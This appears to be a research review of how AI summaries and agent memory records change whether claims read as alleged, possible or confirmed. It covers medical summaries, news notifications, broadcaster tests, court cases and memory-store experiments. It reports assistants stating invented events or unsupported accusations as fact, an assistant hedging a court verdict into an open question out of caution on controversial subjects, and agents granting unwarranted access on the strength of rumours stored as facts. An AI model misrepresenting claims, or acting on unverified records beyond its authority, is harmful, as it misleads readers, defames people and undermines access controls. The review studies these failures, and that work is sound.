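A second large study counted a different change. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two experts checked the conclusions of every text for three features:

- a generic statement, which drops the number or group of people studied, such as "parental warmth is protective"
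- the present tense, so that a drug that lowered blood pressure in a trial now "lowers" it
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a therapy, in place of a report that patients benefited from it

A text with any of the three counted as generalised. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed well with the first two (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

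The table covers 100 abstracts from leading medical journals and the summaries that each model wrote when simply asked for one.

| Text | Share with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
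| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% |

In 48 of the 100 summaries, ChatGPT-4o introduced a generalised conclusion, and in 3 it removed one. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them generalise more.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts and that the Claude models did not. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, double the abstracts' 20% and close to the 41% of ChatGPT-4.5, which was one of the six. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to generalise more. This was true of LLaMA and Claude, but the newest GPT model generalised less than the two before it.

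Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalise as 39 times that of the abstracts, but 39 is a ratio of odds. The rates in the table are 89% for LLaMA 3.3 and 20% for the abstracts, so LLaMA 3.3 generalised about four and a half times as often.

The method also misses generalisations added to a text that already contains one, because a single broad statement is enough to count the text as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested the four older models on 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Of those, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, so a summary could score worse than its original for only the other 12.

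### Scope and certainty

These results are mostly about a claim's scope (the people, times and circumstances it covers), not its certainty. In a trial of patients having a hip or knee replaced, those on aspirin had more blood clots than those on enoxaparin, another blood thinner. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as a generalisation, since the result now seems to cover all such patients. But "suggests" is weaker than the abstract's wording, so the judge in Belem and colleagues' study might have classed it as deflation.

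A summary can also drop a hedge without changing how Peters and Chin-Yee's method would code the claim. "The drug may prevent strokes" and "The drug prevents strokes" would get the same code, because both are generic and in the present tense.

Some summaries both widen a claim and strengthen it. One study found that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o presented this correlation as cause and effect when it wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

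The two studies' findings also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at 0 than at 1, and most of the extra distortion was inflation. The studies tested different models and counted different changes, so both may be right, but a user can't assume that lowering the temperature will preserve a claim's level of certainty.

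Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise medical research for other clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries of 100 articles were not significantly more general than the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries. Using the same articles makes this comparison better controlled than the one with news stories. But it compares careful specialists, a more demanding standard than a university press office, with three models that generalise fairly freely, and it includes no Claude model.

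### Should a summary generalise?

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee treat ordinary scientific reasoning as an error. An abstract is among the most cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, researchers are supposed to explain what their results might mean beyond the people they studied, and they often go much further than the models did. Readers expect a summary to include some of that explanation. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not that they mislead anyone.

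Grawitch is right about part of what the study counts. Doctors run trials to learn how to treat future patients, and "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a natural way to report the result of a good trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalisations are warranted, and they did not judge which ones were. Recommendations were the most worrying of the three features and the rarest. In its summaries of 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic statement 51 times, the present tense 41 times and a recommendation fewer than ten times.

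The objection is weaker where the models summarised full articles, because these normally include a discussion section, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were still more than six times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles. Researchers who generalise in a discussion section are also giving their own view and have to defend it, but when a summary generalises for them, readers will attribute the broader claim to the researchers. Someone who wants to know what a study might mean can ask for that separately.

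Grawitch also tested the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. As he notes, a test on one article is only an anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume the 2025 rates still hold.

### Suspected diagnoses in hospital notes

In a hospital, the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can determine whether a patient gets another scan or a course of antibiotics. Du and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on their benchmark of hospital documents. Each model wrote a handover summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The ranges cover the three models' results with a simple prompt.

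| | Handover summary | Version for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the new text still mentions | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Moved part of the way towards certainty | 5–6% | 4% |
| More hedged than before | 2% | 1–2% |

The models turned 15% to 23% of all the problems in the source documents into definite statements, counting the problems they left out in the total. Telling the models to preserve hedges lowered the rates, but not to zero.

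These are the worst figures in any of the studies, and they probably overstate how often models change certainty. More than a third of the benchmark's entries are negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which should be easy for models to keep. Yet in Claude's versions for patients, only 34% of the problems it mentioned kept their level of certainty. That is slightly less than the negations' share of the benchmark, so Claude could have scored 34% by preserving the negations and losing every hedge. More likely, the scoring missed some faithful rewording, such as "you do not have pneumonia". The models may also have left out negated problems more often than suspected ones, which would make the low score less surprising.

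The models can usually distinguish levels of certainty when asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly sorted 78% of 500 phrases into five levels when shown them one at a time. It was almost always right about negations and least accurate on "possible".

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), a newer study, reached nearly the opposite result. It used a language model to add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to one note from each of 300 hospital admissions. Nothing else in the patient's record mentioned the diagnosis. Six models then wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, once from the altered record and once from a matching record without the addition.

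Models added a diagnosis in 2.5% to 31.2% of the summaries, depending on the model and the kind of diagnosis. They nearly always presented it as a possibility. At most 0.6% of the pairs had a summary that stated it as confirmed.

That percentage makes the models look better because most of the summaries it counts left the diagnosis out. Among summaries that mentioned the diagnosis, the model with the highest rate presented it as confirmed in about one in sixteen, and several models never did. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs and found that the diagnosis carried over in ten, always as a possibility.

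Liu and colleagues had told the models to hedge whatever the notes hedged, but that can't explain the whole gap, because when Du and colleagues gave a similar instruction, 24% to 29% of the problems in the handover summaries still became definite. Differences in scoring probably explain more of it. Liu and colleagues followed one clearly worded diagnosis and scored it with a language model that had to quote the passage mentioning it, while Du and colleagues tracked thousands of phrases that a program had extracted with some errors. Liu and colleagues' models were also mostly newer. On balance, their result is the better evidence that a recent model can keep an explicit "possible" when told to, but it doesn't show how models handle the messier hedges in real notes, or what they do with a simple prompt.

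Summaries that kept the hedge could still cause harm, because some of the hedged diagnoses should never have been in the notes. The clinician judged that 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses were possibilities the record did not support. Seven of those 14 appeared in a summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

### Which models the studies cover

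Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Peters and Chin-Yee finished their tests in March 2025, and Du and colleagues used two models from 2025 and an open model of similar age. Liu and colleagues tested several models from 2026, but the rules for the patient data required them to use models they could run on their own computers. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, and their most capable models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

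None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and trends within model families are little help in predicting how those models would do. Larger Claude models inflated scientific news less than smaller ones. However, LLaMA 3.3 generalised far more than LLaMA 2, and GPT-5.4 inflated less but deflated more than its smaller version.

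## How often do news summaries turn allegations into facts?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often news summaries turn allegations into facts, or warrants into arrests. The evidence consists of a few well-documented errors and some large studies that measured something broader. In one of the largest, journalists found serious problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of AI assistants' answers about the news, but those assistants were answering questions rather than summarising supplied articles.

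### Apple's notification summaries

The words "Netanyahu arrested" appeared in a notification that combined three New York Times articles on different topics. Ken Schwencke caught the error, according to a blog post by Willison (2024). The newspaper declined to comment to BBC News.

Three weeks later Apple launched the feature in Britain, and within days it produced the false alert that the BBC complained about, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. The rest of the notification, about the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria and the president of South Korea, was accurate. The New York Times notification was also partly right, since it gave the correct stage of Jussie Smollett's case. Readers of either notification had no way to tell which part was false.

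The Netanyahu alert is a stage change, so an editor could have corrected it by naming the right step. An editor could only have deleted the Mangione alert, because the event was invented and had no earlier or weaker version to report. The model may have confused Mangione with Thompson, who was shot, but Apple has not explained the error.

Neither alert dropped a hedge or an attribution. A headline such as "ICC issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu" contains no "alleged" or "may" to drop, so a checker that detects only missing hedges and attributions would pass both alerts.

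On 16 January 2025, Apple told developers that it was switching off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The New York Times' *Apple Plans to Disable A.I. Features Summarizing News Notifications* (2025) reports that the company planned to bring them back after improving them. Summaries for other apps stayed, with a warning that the feature was unfinished and could make errors. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that these summaries now appeared in italics. The italics show that a summary was generated by software, but they don't mark which words may be wrong.

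News summaries returned six months later in a test version of Apple's next operating system. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describes a settings screen with three groups of apps. Only the news group had a warning in red text that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines" and that users should verify the information. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that the feature then came back for everyone.

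Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26* reports that Apple said it had improved the summaries. Apple's claim is hard to judge without an error rate from before or after the change. When the BBC complained, Apple had not disclosed how many errors users had reported.

One outside test suggests that Apple's model often summarises ambiguous text as if it had only one meaning. For *On-Device Foundational Biases*, AI Forensics gave the model 70,000 short scenarios about people at work, in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" (an invented example). In 77% of the summaries, the model tied the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous scenarios about social groups, it invented an association 15% of the time.

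AI Forensics wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous, so the 77% rate is weak evidence about ordinary headlines, and the test involved pronouns rather than allegations. But the error has the same form as reporting an arrest when the source leaves open whether one has happened. The test also makes the small size of Apple's model a less likely explanation for the error. The model has about 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, but Google's Gemma3-1B, a third as big, invented associations in only 6% of the social scenarios.

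### What the broadcasters counted

The best figures on AI and news come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

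Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues (ones that could materially mislead a reader).

| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Enough context | 14% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% |
| Opinions added by the assistant | 6% of the answers that drew on the broadcaster's content |

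Gemini raises the overall figure. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. All four had similar rates of accuracy issues, at 18% to 22%.

These percentages are error rates for answers to questions, not for summaries. A summary of an article has one source text, and a checker can compare the two. An assistant answering a question first chooses its sources, may combine several and may pick old ones. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. The study rightly counts that answer as inaccurate, but an assistant could give it by faithfully reporting an old article, so it doesn't show whether the assistant preserves what a source says.

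The sourcing figure is even less relevant to the question. An answer could fail because it had no links, even if it correctly presented every claim as alleged, possible or confirmed. Gemini gave no links in 42% of its answers.

Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including altered quotes. This less prominent figure comes closer to measuring how often allegations are presented as facts, but it also counts wrong dates and numbers.

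### What the 6% includes

The journalists were asked whether each answer was clear about "what is someone's opinion and what is fact". This wording fits allegations poorly, because "The mayor took bribes" is a claim of fact no matter who makes it. A journalist who reads the question literally might record the omission of "prosecutors say" under accuracy instead.

Some evaluators did include disputed claims of fact. Copilot told Radio-Canada, as fact, that US tariffs were equivalent to those of America's trading partners and that the calculation took account of subsidies, taxes and regulations. This was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. The evaluator objected to the missing attribution, which is the same error as dropping "prosecutors say" from a summary of a criminal case.

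The 6% is also an average that includes answers with hardly any opinions to mislabel, such as those about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The rate must be higher among answers that relay a disputed claim, but the study doesn't report how many of those there were.

Individual broadcasters each rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, and their reported rates ranged from 1% (about one answer) to 17% (about 20). The EBU suggests that part of this variation may come from how strictly the journalists judged, despite its efforts to make their judgments consistent.

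Alongside the study, the broadcasters published a guide for developers, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the errors into much finer categories. None of these is specifically for errors that change whether a claim is alleged, possible or confirmed. The table takes examples from the guide and adds what happened to the claim in each.

| What the assistant did | Change of standing | The guide's category |
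|---|---|---|
| Copilot gave the White House's account of its tariffs as fact | Attribution dropped | Opinion not signposted |
| Perplexity mixed the two sides' claims about Ukraine and NATO without saying whose they were | Attribution dropped | Viewpoint omitted |
| Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's reports about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not given one | Left open, now denied | Failure of reasoning |
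| Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, months after he had won | Confirmed, now possible | Wrong chronology |
| Copilot credited a German broadcaster with a researcher's finding about wildfires | Wrong claimant | Incorrect attribution of opinion |

Two dropped attributions ended up in different categories, so a count based on those categories would split such errors between them. The guide's requirements for context include conveying how certain a statement is, but its list of context errors covers only missing facts, missing viewpoints and irrelevant material. The closest entry in the guide is "over-confident tone", listed under operational problems.

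### Attributions that survive but mislead

Assistants often attributed claims to the wrong source. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" thought Orbán had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had only reported such criticism. In the wildfire example, the finding attributed to the broadcaster ZDF came from Clair Barnes of Imperial College London, whom ZDF had quoted.

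DeepSeek R1 made the same mistake on FactBank when it attributed a quoted person's view to the author. In news, this error can make a claim look stronger, because readers give more weight to a broadcaster known for neutrality than to one side's critics. It can also damage the broadcaster, and SVT called Gemini's answer "deeply troubling".

A hedge can also appear where it doesn't belong. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini replied that he had "allegedly" done so and cited a segment by a comedian. "Allegedly" implies that someone made a serious accusation, but the comedian was joking. A checker looking for hedges would miss this error.

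A summary can keep a hedge but omit the probability. After the Myanmar earthquake, a United States Geological Survey forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000". "Could" is fair here, but readers can't tell from it whether the agency thought such a toll was likely or unlikely. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, which rated the answer, wanted Gemini to keep the percentage.

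### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in that test (about 43 of 362) to 3% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study (about 7 of 237).

The fall is too large to be explained by random variation in the assistants' answers, although answers to the same question tend to share errors, so there is less independent evidence than the totals suggest. The questions also changed. Because 22 organisations had to coordinate, they chose the 2025 questions further in advance, and the set contained fewer developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

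But the comparison may also understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second.

The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell much less, from 31% to 25%, which suggests that something specific changed in how assistants present opinions. The BBC and EBU researchers noticed fewer opinionated conclusions at the end of answers. If that explains most of the improvement in presenting opinions, the assistants mainly got better at leaving out their own views, and not necessarily at keeping attributions such as "the minister said".

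Both rounds tested models that are now old. In the 2025 round, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, both several generations behind the models of late 2026.

### Turning a verdict into an open question

The BBC's first round also produced a clear case of deflation. Juries convicted Lucy Letby, an English nurse, of murdering and attempting to murder babies in her care. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that Gemini said it was "up to each individual to decide" whether she was innocent or guilty. According to Nieman Lab, Gemini had been asked whether she was innocent, and its answer omitted her convictions.

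A reader who had never heard of the case would conclude from Gemini's sentence that no court had decided it. The answer combines omission with deflation, because it leaves out the convictions and makes the question they answered look open. Every word is still defensible, since people can believe what they like about a verdict. A good answer would report the verdicts first and could then add that some people dispute them.

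The assistant probably made this error because it avoids taking sides on controversial subjects, and it applied the same caution to a matter on which a court had already ruled. Adding hedges would therefore be a poor remedy for crime news summaries that present allegations as facts. It would correct some summaries that report charges as convictions, but it would also make some real convictions read as matters of opinion.

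Tobitt lists the Letby answer among examples of assistants inserting opinions, so someone looking only at the BBC's results for opinion and fact could miss it.

Assistants weakened other established facts in the 2025 study. Gemini cast doubt on Trump's re-election while linking to a White House page that had the correct information. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. This goes beyond deflation because Gemini denied a confirmed event.

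### Error lists that include standing

Researchers who study summaries of conversations have used error categories that come closer to identifying allegations turned into facts. CONFIT, a 2022 paper on training models to summarise dialogue, has separate categories for errors of tense, modality and negation. TofuEval, a 2024 benchmark that includes broadcast interviews, has one category for opinions stated as fact and another for errors of tense, aspect and modality.

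These categories would catch many changes of standing:

- "The minister may resign" becomes "The minister will resign", which is a modality error.
- "The minister will resign" becomes "The minister has resigned", which is a tense error.
- "The minister thinks the bill is unfair" becomes "The bill is unfair", which is an opinion stated as fact.

TofuEval puts the errors about the resignation in one category, so a total for that category would not show whether the model was dropping hedges or getting the timing of events wrong. These two kinds of error need different checks.

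Neither list has a category for stage changes. An annotator could record "Netanyahu arrested" as a tense error, because the summary treats a future event as past, or as information that isn't in the source. They would more likely count a charge that becomes a conviction as added information, along with invented names and numbers. So even a precise count of errors using either list wouldn't show how often stage changes occur.

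### Warrants, charges and convictions

The closest thing to a stage change in the EBU study concerns Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court quashed. ChatGPT's response to the BBC was that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way.

ChatGPT described every stage correctly but put them in the wrong order, so in its version the police did nothing until a court forced them to. The BBC's evaluator called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected that it would have led to a complaint if a journalist had written it.

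The study could not have measured such errors reliably, because few of its shared questions were about criminal cases. One of these, "What did Marine Le Pen do?", concerned the French politician's prosecution for embezzlement and drew about 90 answers across all assistants and broadcasters. If assistants named the wrong legal stage 2% of the time, there would be about two such errors, too few to estimate a rate or compare models. The EBU describes only other kinds of errors in the answers to this question. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Le Pen's likely successor lacked "experience", where the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation".

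Readers can also easily spot a stage error in news about a presidential candidate or a prime minister. Many people knew at once that nobody had arrested Netanyahu. If a summary reports that an unknown shopkeeper "was convicted" when prosecutors have only charged him, perhaps a few dozen readers will know this is wrong, and possibly none of them will post a screenshot. Collections of publicly reported errors will therefore contain too few stage errors about ordinary people, who also have the least power to get them corrected.

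The rates of certainty distortion for scientific findings rewritten as news can't show how often news summaries turn allegations into facts. They measure how sure a sentence sounds, and "A court issued a warrant for his arrest" sounds as sure as "Police arrested him". A judge that compares only certainty could correctly rate the two sentences as equal and miss that a warrant had been changed into an arrest.

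Court judgments can mislead in the same way as the International Criminal Court's announcement, because a sentence may depend on an earlier attribution. A judgment usually sets out each side's claims before explaining what the court accepts. Suppose a passage on the defendant's case begins "The company says that its driver was sober" and continues "He had slept well and the road was icy." A summary that copies only the second sentence presents the company's account as a finding, even if the court later rejects it.

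### False accusations in court

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when an AI summary makes a false accusation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. For some searches, these summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams and dubious subscription schemes. The Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that the claims were "not even made in the search results".

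Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they list, because they merely help people find it. The Munich court, however, held that AI Overviews are Google's own content because they contain "independent, new, and substantive statements". It issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims and ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal.

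The overview applied the accusations to the wrong companies, and the pages about the other companies may have stated them just as firmly. One word does affect whether a claim reads as alleged or confirmed, because the overview reportedly said that one publisher was "known" for shady business practices. In FactBank's terms, "known" commits the writer to the claim, while "accused of" would not have.

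An American court reached a different result in a case with a different kind of error: ChatGPT invented an accusation but still presented it as an accusation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, and the journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist had reason not to take the answer as fact.

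Neither case involved a summary that dropped the attribution from a real accusation. Suppose a newspaper reports that a customer accuses a builder of fraud, and an AI overview states that the builder committed fraud. The claim would be in the source, so the builder could not argue, as the Munich publishers did, that it was absent from the search results. The Munich court also objected that the overviews were self-contained and did not refer to other possible interpretations. That argument seems to fit better, because dropping "a customer says" removes such a reference.

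Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the linked sources. That defence would be stronger when a summary drops an attribution, because anyone who opened the newspaper article would see who had made the accusation. The court rejected it in the publishers' case, and there is reason to doubt that many readers check. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. The EBU's journalists found that working through a single answer could take several hours.

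## What happens when AI agents store summaries as memory?

Independent studies from 2026 found that an AI agent usually acts on a rumour as fact once it has stored it as a plain statement. Their results vary much more on how often stored text fails to preserve whether a claim was alleged, possible or confirmed. The figures range from about 1% of summaries to about two-thirds of stored claims, partly because each study counts something different.

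### From remark to record to decision

An agent is a language model that carries out a task, such as answering email or fixing code, over many steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it has to shorten the earlier text.

AI agents store summaries in two ways. In compaction, a model summarises the work so far, the software drops most of the history, and the agent carries on from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long tasks, with many systems triggering it well before their context window is full. For long-term memory, products such as mem0 and LangMem pick out facts from a conversation, store them as short records and retrieve the relevant ones in later conversations.

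An agent's later steps work from the condensed text. Someone who doubts a news summary can open the article, but an agent often has only the summary. A compaction summary is also the starting point for the next one. Min and Chen (2026) point out in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that later steps therefore treat whatever the summary contains as established.

In Kwon's example, the remark "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" became a dated record that Alice was an administrator. In FactBank's terms, the remark's author is uncommitted about the promotion, while the record's author is certain. If an agent finds only the record, granting Alice an administrator's access is the right decision based on the information it has.

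Kwon ran a version of this with two copies of mem0. One rewrote the hearsay as a fact with a date attached, and the agent that read it granted access. The other had the FACTWASH checker attached and kept the attribution, so its agent referred the request to a person. This demonstrates the failure but doesn't measure how often it happens, and in another run mem0 stored nothing from the same remark.

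### How often records lose standing

Kwon also labelled real memory records by hand and classified the errors in those that would mislead a later reader. Of 20 misleading records from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other marker. Of 29 misleading records from business emails, only 2 (7%) had. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. One email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the record read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics".

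Both percentages are shares of the bad records, not of all records. The emails produced 94 usable labels, so the two losses were about 2% of the records Kwon checked. The paper's abstract describes the whole collection as labelled blind (without seeing what FACTWASH had flagged), but according to the main text, only the emails were. The hearsay conversations were constructed for an earlier study, so 55% is best read as an upper bound for that setting. Kwon, the only labeller, relabelled 40 records and gave just 28 of them the same label as before. The gap between the two settings is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

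In another test, Kwon gave an unmodified copy of mem0 ten hedged remarks. mem0 stored records from eight of them, and FACTWASH flagged five of those records. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a statement that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". FACTWASH also wrongly flagged one of five records made from confident remarks, so some of the five flags on hedged remarks may also be mistaken. With only eight records, the flag rate could plausibly be from 31% to 86%.

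Memory systems may be more likely to drop signs that a claim is hearsay than a word like "probably". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested Zep, a memory product that stores facts as links in a graph, on claims about 12 people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as an unqualified fact, but it did so with 11 of the 12 rumours and all 12 attributed claims.

In the largest independent study, *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 conversations in which a claim comes only from a source that can't settle it. For example, a third party reports where the user lives, or the assistant suggests a plan that the user never accepts. Seven models each wrote memory records from these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real products.

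On average, the records left out 74.0% of the claims, kept 8.2% with their origin clear, and presented 17.8% with more authority than their origin allowed, for instance by recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. So about two-thirds of the stored claims were given too much authority. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate of such claims, at 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the claims, and nearly half of those were given too much authority. The study's measure depends on what a record may be used for, so it doesn't exactly match whether a claim is still marked as alleged, possible or confirmed. A language model did the scoring.

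*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports far lower rates for two small models that summarised their own progress on invented office and coding tasks. Two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and an unsupported restriction in 1.2% and 2.4%. Some of the false approvals were stage changes, such as recording a pending request as approved or keeping an approval after the manager had withdrawn it.

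These are minimum rates, because the readers saw only summaries that a program had already flagged. But they are probably so low mainly because Chu counted all summaries of ordinary tasks, whereas Zhan and colleagues put a doubtful claim in every conversation. We should therefore expect worse records from an agent that often handles doubtful claims, such as office gossip, than from one that handles invoices.

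### What agents do with the record

Kwon tested how much a record's wording affects decisions by skipping the storage step and putting the record straight into the prompt. The agent controlled access to a company's resources and could grant a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Alice had only viewer access, the lowest level, but the record contained a claim that she was an administrator. The table shows how often each model gave her access she shouldn't have had.

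| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, as something "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
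| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Something "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because Kwon fixed the mix of requests in advance, and the models granted every request an administrator could make but refused those only an owner could make. A different mix would have given a different number. The useful information is how far the other cells fall below 81%.

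Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a record sounds, not to whose claim it is. The two rows with "a user" as the claimant support this well, because the models mostly obeyed what a user "states" and never what a user "thinks". De Marneffe and colleagues found that many human readers of news sentences also treat "said" as a sign that something is true.

The evidence that the claimant doesn't matter is weaker. "A user" is the only weak claimant in the table, and Haiku trusted it less. An agent should believe the system of record about clearances, and naming it couldn't raise a rate that was already at its maximum.

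Zhan and colleagues come close to an independent replication, with newer models and a wider range of claimants. When a record gave only the claim, their agents took an action that the claim's origin didn't justify in 50.3% of cases. When the record's text also said where the claim came from, the rate fell only to 40.5%. The rate fell for all seven models, so attribution helps, but not nearly enough to rely on.

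Some hedges also work much better than others. In Kwon's tests, four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat statement. Their explanations suggest different reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they granted these requests, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of the 19 it granted. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, wrongly granted access in only 5% of cases across three hearsay wordings. The best models of late 2026 may therefore handle such wordings better than this table suggests.

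A false record can also lead an agent to deny access. When Alice was an administrator but the record listed her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested refused her legitimate requests. This rules out the simpler explanation that agents tend to approve requests.

In a second task, where the agent approved expenses against a budget, naming a claimant again made no difference, and hedges had less effect than in the first task. Three of the five models overspent almost as often when the budget was recorded as "probably around" a figure as when it was recorded without a hedge, and Llama did only slightly better. This may be reasonable, because "probably around $5,000" sounds more like an approximation than an expression of doubt.

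### Is the rewriting to blame?

*Manufactured Confidence* has one author and uses invented scenarios, usually with a few dozen requests per condition. It provides clear evidence of what these models did with a given record, but less convincing evidence of why the record ended up that way.

Both mem0 and LangMem stored flat statements from all five test remarks. Kwon describes memory products as turning a "casual, hedged remark" into a confident fact, but none of the five remarks contains a hedge. One reads "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The records left out that a user had said this, which matters, but the user hadn't expressed any doubt. The Zep test and the later mem0 test are better evidence because their remarks were hedged or attributed.

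A comparison with a simple store that kept one of these remarks word for word supports the same conclusion. Sonnet stopped giving Alice access when given the original wording, but the other four models granted just as many requests as before. For those four, the rewriting did not cause the bad decision, because they accepted the remark even in its original form.

### When a true remark goes out of date

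A record that was accurate and certain when stored can still cause errors later. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone correctly says that Alice has become an administrator. She later loses the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, the memory systems mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent made no wrongful grants. When the change happened somewhere the memory system had no access to, both still listed her as an administrator. The agent then gave Alice access she was no longer entitled to in 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

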